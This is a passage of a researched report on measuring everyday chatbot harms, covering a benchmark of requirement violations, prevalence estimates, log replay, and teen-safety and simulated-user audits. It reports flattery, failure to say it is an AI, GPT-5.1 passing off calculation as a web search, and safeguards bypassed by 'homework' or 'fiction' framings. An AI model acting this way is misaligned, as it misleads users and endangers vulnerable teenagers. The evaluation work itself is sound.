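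The researchers then searched WildChat's 1.4 million English messages for casual chat in which ChatGPT's first reply broke a requirement. Filtering with three increasingly capable models kept the cost down. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 322 real opening messages. They added 647 by having language models rewrite other WildChat messages to make a violation more likely. No reply had broken the requirement about new channels, so the test covers the other nine requirements.

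Three older models answered all 969 messages. Each requirement that at least one of them broke became a check for that message, giving 3,147 checks. A model's violation rate is the share of these checks it fails. The rate does not measure how common violations are in everyday conversations, since the messages were selected because they had caused trouble.

| Model | Checks failed on real messages | Checks failed on rewritten messages | All checks |
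|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | 14.6% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 18.2% | 19.7% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 33.5% | 26.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 39.9% | 30.8% | about 34% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 34.8% | 42.2% | about 40% |

Grok improved the most. Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks, the worst result of the 26 models tested, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the best result. Yet on real messages, Claude Opus 5.5 did little better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of ability, so a more capable model does not necessarily fail fewer checks. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

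The overall rates also don't show some persistent weaknesses. Grok 4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on whether it tells users that it is an AI, and GPT-6 Astra failed 58.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 percentage points worse on these checks than Claude Opus 4.7.

Results on the real messages are safer to rely on than results on the rewrites. When seven annotators tried to tell a real message from a rewrite that had passed a test of naturalness, they chose correctly only 29% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the annotators probably noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Huang and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the rewrites seem natural.

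### The 229 longer conversations

The opening messages had been public since May 2026, so companies could have trained their September models on them. To check for this, Huang and colleagues kept a second set private. It consists of 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns. In each, ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did, so a test of first replies alone would have missed the failure.

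For each turn, a model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. It fails a check if any of its replies breaks the requirement. Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of these checks and GPT-6 Astra 24.0%, again the two lowest failure rates, so their lead on the public messages does not seem to come only from having seen the test.

The higher rates do not prove that the models get worse as a conversation goes on. A model with a constant 10% chance of breaking a requirement in each reply would have a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three replies (1 − 0.9³). The changes in ranking are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in those conversations.

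### Estimating how many people are affected

OpenAI searched its ordinary traffic and estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI considers attachment a concern when it comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations.

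To make these estimates, OpenAI described in detail what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matches in real conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. Some people may be in both groups.

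Small errors can greatly distort such figures. If 700 of one million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 560 users correctly and about 999 wrongly. The total, 1,559 users or 0.156%, is more than twice the true share, and almost two-thirds of those flagged are false alarms.

A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them:

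true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.156% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.07%, which is correct. But if the company believed the false-alarm rate was 0.05% when it was really 0.1%, the formula would give about 0.13%. Among 800 million users, that estimate would be too high by roughly 500,000 people.

OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially. But it hasn't published the detector's error rates or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell whether the true number is closer to 200,000 or a million. Even so, the estimates are good evidence that the problem is too large to ignore.

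OpenAI's 0.07% also measures something different from the similar figure of 0.076% for Claude conversations with severe potential for reality distortion. OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, regardless of how well ChatGPT responded, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's answers might mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill.

### Replaying conversations through a new model

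Developers can also use logs to predict failures before release. OpenAI's researchers did this by having an unreleased model rewrite the last answer in recent conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at data from real use.

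The forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes, but their accuracy about the actual rates is less clear. The technology site gmagazine reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers might be forecast at 15 or about 7. The largest errors were around tenfold. gmagazine also reports that the method was not clearly better overall than assuming a new model would fail as often as the last one. It was most useful when a failure's frequency changed substantially, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

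Replaying conversations can also uncover failures that nobody has identified yet. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. According to gmagazine, an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release.

The method's main limitation is that the user would have replied differently to the new model's answer. Suppose a user asked whether a partner's silence was manipulative. The old model's answer was to ask the partner, and the user agreed to try. The new model's answer is that the silence is a classic form of abuse. A grader can mark that answer as a failure, but the user never read it, so the log contains no reply to it. The user might have objected or asked for help writing a break-up message.

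The 229 conversations in EUDAIMONIA have the same limitation, because the user's messages stay fixed whatever the model writes. This limitation matters most for harms that grow as the user keeps asking for confirmation and the model keeps giving it. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually escalated during a conversation, as users built on beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Replay can catch the first bad answer but not the escalation that follows. This may be one reason OpenAI's forecast of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 was only a third of the rate it later measured.

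Conversations with agents that use tools are also difficult to replay because, as Williams and colleagues explain, the developer may have to reconstruct files, websites or other outside systems as they were at the time. Old conversations come from users of the old product, so they cannot represent the people a new model or feature will attract.

### Complaints and public incident reports

Logs, complaints and public incident reports each record only some failures. Suppose a man sends his girlfriend a harsh message that a chatbot drafted, and she leaves him. The log contains the draft, but it shows his regret only if he returns to the conversation and mentions it. The developer receives a complaint only if he blames the chatbot and takes the trouble to write. The case enters a public database only if someone publicizes it and submits it.

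*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two such databases. For each incident, two of the researchers recorded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Most incidents involved failures in how people used the technology, including deliberate misuse, and most of the harm was to people other than the user.

Conversation logs are poor at revealing harm to people outside the conversation. If someone uses a chatbot to write messages in another person's name, the log may show an ordinary request and a satisfied user. The person being impersonated might complain to the police or a journalist, and their case might then reach an incident database.

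Harms that accumulate over time are more likely to appear in logs than in incident reports. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Growing dependence on a chatbot has no obvious date, so Li and colleagues expect such harms to be largely absent from their data. They also caution that the number of reports probably does not reflect how common each harm is.

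In one week's sample from a single chatbot, Sharma and colleagues found about 720 conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. That is more than the number of incidents of all kinds that Li and colleagues analysed. The counts are not equivalent, because a language model labelled the conversations and some of its labels will be wrong, while two people studied each of Li and colleagues' incidents and discussed their disagreements.

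Incident reports can be uncertain too. When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers treated the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was. A developer can learn from such a report that something can happen and is worth searching for, then use logs to estimate roughly how often it does.

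### Privacy, reviewers and unforeseen harms

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a company's employees, so every study of logs intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic reduced that intrusion by having software summarize groups of conversations, but lost some accuracy because the summaries did not always match the transcripts. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so its researchers had to use rated conversations to study the trend over a year.

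Studying each conversation separately also protects privacy, but it means researchers can't see what happens to a person over several weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. To find a user who is becoming dependent on Claude, the company would have to link that person's conversations, which is more intrusive than counting isolated cases.

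Privacy also limits who can check a company's findings. OpenAI notes that developers usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers, so often only the company that built a model has the best evidence about it. OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations, as a substitute for the private ones it replays. Williams and colleagues consider such collections a useful starting point but say they cannot replace a representative sample of current traffic. OpenAI's own sample is also incomplete, because the company replays only conversations from users who allow it to use their data.

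Human review is another bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One reviewer, Sarah, felt that her job was like reading people's diaries.

A small team would struggle to review every flagged user. If OpenAI's detector flagged 560,000 users a week and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 47,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly 1,200 people. Many of the cases would be false alarms. A stricter detector would flag fewer users but miss more people who need help. Even a correct judgement is of little use to someone in immediate danger if it comes several days later.

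All of these methods require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. It has since used language models to find problems that nobody has defined. The models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and group similar cases to reveal common themes.

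This could find the man who regretted sending a harsh message, but it would tend to miss people who are happy with a harmful answer. In Anthropic's data, users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattered participants were more satisfied than those who were not flattered. A developer could instead have people read a random sample of conversations. At the rate Anthropic measured, they would have to read about 1,300 private conversations to find one with severe potential for reality distortion.

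## Testers and simulated users who play ordinary people

Developers can find a failure in conversation logs only after real people have encountered it. To find everyday failures before release, they can ask skilled testers to behave like ordinary users, or have a language model play them. Either way, someone must guess what the user wants, how they write and when they give up. Testers can find some failures even if that guess is wrong, such as a parental control that anyone can switch off. But they can't find out how people grow dependent on a chatbot by pretending to be dependent.

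### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test with more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

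The testers registered accounts with ages from 13 to 17, on free and paid plans, and linked some to a parent's account. They played teenagers who ranged from curious to provocative. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the organisation bases its tests on expert advice, existing benchmarks and "examples of real conversations between kids". Children may write differently to a chatbot than to one another.

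The main failures were in alerts to parents, crisis support, friend-like conversation, homework and age detection. The homework failure was the simplest. Parents can set hours when new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT turns this mode on by adding "@study" to the teenager's message, and testers who deleted the tag got finished assignments every time.

To test age detection, the testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and summer camps. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched on the teen protections.

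ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used before the launch.

The homework and age failures hardly depend on how well the testers play their roles. A real teenager with an assignment due could delete the same word and would have no reason to report the failure. Testers are therefore especially useful for finding failures that users welcome.

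They also noticed that while one tester was describing four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask for feedback on a new version: "Which response do you prefer?" This fault affects other evidence, because some of the preferences OpenAI collects may come from people in a crisis.

### Alerts to parents

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who read OpenAI's announcement would expect ChatGPT to tell them if their child was in trouble. To test whether it would, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers, each with a backstory, opening messages and instructions for how the disclosures should deepen. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up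 to an hour for two of the characters. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and none led to an alert.

Two accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Testers entered 990 prompts in one account before the launch and triggered two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. They entered 450 prompts in the other after the launch and triggered two alerts, both within an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

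OpenAI disputes the findings. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. OpenAI also said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that it aims to send alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, the minimum time OpenAI had given it.

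If 13 accounts could have produced an alert and none did, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper limit). If only five had been linked for long enough to produce one, the limit would be 45%. Either rate would be alarmingly low for conversations this explicit, but the evidence is weaker than "more than a dozen accounts" suggests.

Account history is also only one possible explanation. The post-launch account that triggered alerts was on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free, and it had received hundreds of prompts on many conditions. Common Sense Media suspects that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months would be no better protected during a first crisis than someone with a new account. Testers could check this by using accounts for ordinary homework for several weeks before disclosing a crisis.

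"Two alerts in 450 prompts" is not a failure rate either. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, but a parent would not need an alert for each one. A more useful measure would be the share of crises in which a parent received an alert soon enough to act.

### Replies to a teenager in crisis

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers sent the prompts before and after the launch from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

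| What the reply to these 201 prompts contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A question | Nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, so chance could explain it, but the drop in questions from ChatGPT is much too large to be chance. That drop may come from the new teen settings or from a change in the underlying model, and the test could not separate the two. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, users often left out information that a chatbot needed, and a teenager in distress may do the same. ChatGPT asked few questions even after messages like the one about a friend who had said goodbye and stopped answering.

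Common Sense Media wants a chatbot to respond properly to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. A developer could meet that standard by adding a hotline to every answer. ChatGPT already gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which, according to the clinicians, needed one. Common Sense Media accepts some false alarms because a missed crisis can be fatal, but it acknowledges that teenagers may stop reading referrals they see too often.

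The clinicians considered much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused to give a teenager a minimum number of calories, for example, and urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor. Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT had not directly facilitated suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests.

### "Safety Not Found"

A campaign group reached a much harsher conclusion in November in its report, *Safety Not Found*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises the report's press release, calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Some news reports still use its old name, the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

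Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behaviour, or if it made the behaviour seem normal or attractive.

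By this standard, 41% of the prompts got a harmful answer, or about 49 of 120. The researchers then took the roughly 71 prompts that ChatGPT had handled safely and tried simple bypasses, such as presenting the request as homework or fiction. The share of prompts with a harmful answer rose to 82%, or about 98. The bypasses had therefore worked on

(98 − 49) / 71 ≈ 0.69

or 69% of the prompts they were tried on. The 82% combines both rounds, so further attempts could raise it but never lower it.

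Comparing direct questions with second tries that add an excuse suggests that the safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to what a child could do with the answer. The excuses required no expertise. The researchers got a goodbye note to parents in 57 seconds by calling it a "fiction exercise for homework". A 13-year-old could think of that without intending to attack anything, so the 82% is relevant to ordinary users as well as determined attackers.

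Neither figure measures how common harmful answers are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts about dangerous subjects. If one in 10,000 messages from teenagers resembled these prompts, and ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of those, about 4 in every 100,000 messages would get a harmful answer. If only one in a million messages resembled the prompts, the rate would be about 4 in 10 million. The test provides no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

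The group's earlier figures don't establish a trend either. In its previous study, 638 of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses to fictional teenagers (53%) were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). A fall to 41% would be evidence of improvement only if both studies used the same prompts and standard of harm.

Different standards of harm probably explain much of the disagreement between *Safety Not Found* and Common Sense Media. When the researchers asked for meal plans with very few calories, ChatGPT said it could not create such menus and then gave hypothetical examples, including one for a day with no calories. *Safety Not Found* counts an answer as harmful if it contains enabling information, even alongside a warning or a hotline. Common Sense Media counted crisis referrals, so the same answer would get credit for its hotline, although the group's clinicians also scored the quality of replies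 separately. The prompts differed too. The two groups could learn how much each difference matters by exchanging transcripts and scoring them by both standards.

The two tests agree more closely on alerts. The Irish parent's account received two alerts and the British parent's received one, all about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none.

Both organisations have interests in the outcome. The campaign group says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Sense Media's institute receives money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. These interests could affect which prompts the organisations choose and how strictly they score the answers, but the answers they quote are still evidence of what ChatGPT can write to a child.

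### How a simulated user works

Human testers can hold only a limited number of conversations, and long ones about suicide are hard on them. A language model can play the user thousands of times. This simulated user responds to each answer, whereas PersonaTeaming, described earlier, used personas to rewrite single requests.

The designers write a profile that states who the user is, what troubles them and what they want from the chatbot. One model receives this profile as instructions and writes an opening message. The chatbot under test replies, the first model writes the next message, and the exchange continues until it reaches a limit or meets a condition for stopping. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript against written criteria. People check a sample of the conversations and scores.

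Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, created 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions. The intentions included seeking approval for a false belief, seeking permission for something risky and seeking a chatbot to depend on. The researchers ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations.

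Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Its instructions were to stay in character but also to provoke a safety failure, so this was automated red-teaming by an attacker posing as a patient. A conversation ended when the model judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. The judge scored both individual replies and whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk.

The researchers looked for replies that seem kind on their own but reinforce a person's illness over several turns. Reassurance, for instance, can help someone keep avoiding what they fear. Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was also less common with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same six intentions. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except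 for Grok.

Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on. The design may explain part of this increase, because the simulated user kept pushing and stopped when it judged that it had succeeded. A real patient might push the chatbot in the same way, but might also change the subject or end the conversation.

### How clinicians checked the audit

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate exchanges from the simulations. The clinicians' 488 ratings of concerning behaviour had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was lower, at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but the clinicians disagreed a lot about what was concerning.

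Scores also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, when a copy of itself played the user and other Claude models judged it. When the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles, the score rose to 1.90. That was still below the next best model's 3.02, but that model was scored in the original set-up. To know whether the ranking holds, the researchers would need to test the other chatbots with GPT-5 in both roles too.

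The clinicians also rated the exchanges for realism, judging 44% genuine-sounding, another 36% broadly plausible, and only 1% clearly artificial. This is good evidence that a model can write what a patient might write, but much weaker evidence that the conversations as a group resemble what patients do write. If 100 simulated teenagers all say plainly that they want to die, each may be believable, but a chatbot that handles all 100 well could still fail a real teenager who only hints at it.

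### Simulated users of a companion app

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion app Replika in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Language models drafted descriptions of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and of incels, members of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist picked the most suitable version of each, for a total of nine personas.

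Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the personas, filled in standard psychological questionnaires in character. All the personas scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition. This confirms that the model followed its instructions, but a model told to be depressed will naturally choose answers that indicate depression. The scores also mean that none of the personas had a mild problem.

Each persona first had 40 introductory exchanges with Replika, because such apps often treat new accounts differently from established ones. It then went through scenarios of up to 15 turns on subjects such as self-harm or violent fantasies. Before each message went to Replika, a second model checked whether it fit the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation well enough. If it didn't, the first model had up to two more tries at writing it.

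About 254 of Replika's 1,674 replies (15.2%) were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% in one eating disorder scenario and 56.2% in a scenario about trauma and substance use. Each scenario was short, so these peak rates are based on few replies. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, and almost never disapproval, even when a persona described something dangerous.

The consistency checks, which filter out messages that are out of character, may also remove some of the ways real users confuse a chatbot. Real people contradict themselves, drift off the subject and answer a serious question with "ok". The personas' messages averaged 34 words with a standard deviation of 12, so very short and very long ones must have been uncommon.

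### Where simulated and real users differ

In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did far better than real participants. One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and can repeat the important parts, while real people often leave some out.

A simulated user also pursues its goal until it reaches the limit its designers set, while real users may leave after one bad answer or stay for days. In the logs from the 19 people who reported harm, the shorter half of the conversations had at most 14 messages each, so together they contain at most 9% of all the messages (2,381 × 14 = 33,334, out of 391,562). A test that stops after ten turns, or 20 messages, is similar in length to many of those conversations but misses most of what those users and chatbots wrote.

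Emotion is the hardest to compare between simulated and real users. An automated classifier labelled the Replika personas' messages most often as neutral (19.4%), approving (17.1%), desiring (12.5%) or confused (10.6%). Without labels for real users' messages, it is unclear whether distressed people write this way. Even if the wording matched perfectly, simulated users could not show how replies affect people, for example whether they lose sleep or withdraw from their families.

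### What would show that simulations suffice

How accurate a simulation must be depends on the decision it informs. A developer choosing between two models needs it to rank them correctly. If simulated users encounter failures in 12% of conversations with the old model and 6% with the new one, while the real rates are 2% and 1%, the simulated rates are six times too high but the ranking is correct. If the real rates are instead 1% and 2%, the ranking is wrong and the developer would choose the worse model. A developer who wants to know how many people will be affected also needs the simulated rates to match the real ones.

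A developer could test the ranking by recording its forecasts from simulated users before release, then comparing them with failures in real traffic. OpenAI made this kind of comparison using forecasts from old conversations replayed through GPT-5.4. The developer would need to repeat the test for several models and kinds of user, because one correct ranking could be luck. OpenAI is well placed to do this, since it already tests models with simulated users and measures failures after release.

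Studying crises requires a different design, because researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot they expect to fail. They could take conversations that users have agreed to share, give the simulator the first half, and have it continue the conversation with the same chatbot. They would then check whether simulated and real users quit, sought help or accepted a false belief about equally often. This would show if the simulator is too patient or too easily persuaded. The comparison would leave out people who refuse to share their conversations, who may differ from those who agree.

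### Months of use and unforeseen uses

A simulation can run for 5,000 messages at little cost, but a long relationship involves more than a long transcript. Over several months, a person may lose a job, stop seeing friends or start to plan the day around the chatbot. The simulation's designers would have to invent those events and their effects. If the simulated user then declared its love, this could not show that the chatbot causes attachment, because the declaration might come from the designers' script or the tendencies of the model playing the user.

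Human testers can become attached to a model, as OpenAI's red-teamers did when they told a new voice that they would miss it. A company could pay volunteers to use an unreleased model every day for a month, much as 981 people used ChatGPT in OpenAI's study with MIT. But a month-long test would miss an attachment that takes six months to form, and a company may release several new models in those six months.

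Small details of use, such as whether testers stay in one chat, also affect the results of a long test. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions where they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. A simulation that uses one long chat would therefore overstate how often reminders appear for a teenager who opens a new chat for every subject.

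Uses that no designer imagined are even harder to simulate, because designers base profiles on harms that researchers already know. The audit's five vulnerabilities and the Replika study's five groups are sensible choices, but neither list would have led anyone to simulate a healthy-seeming writer working on a screenplay. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study began as such a writer and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. Designers can now add a similar profile because someone shared the log.
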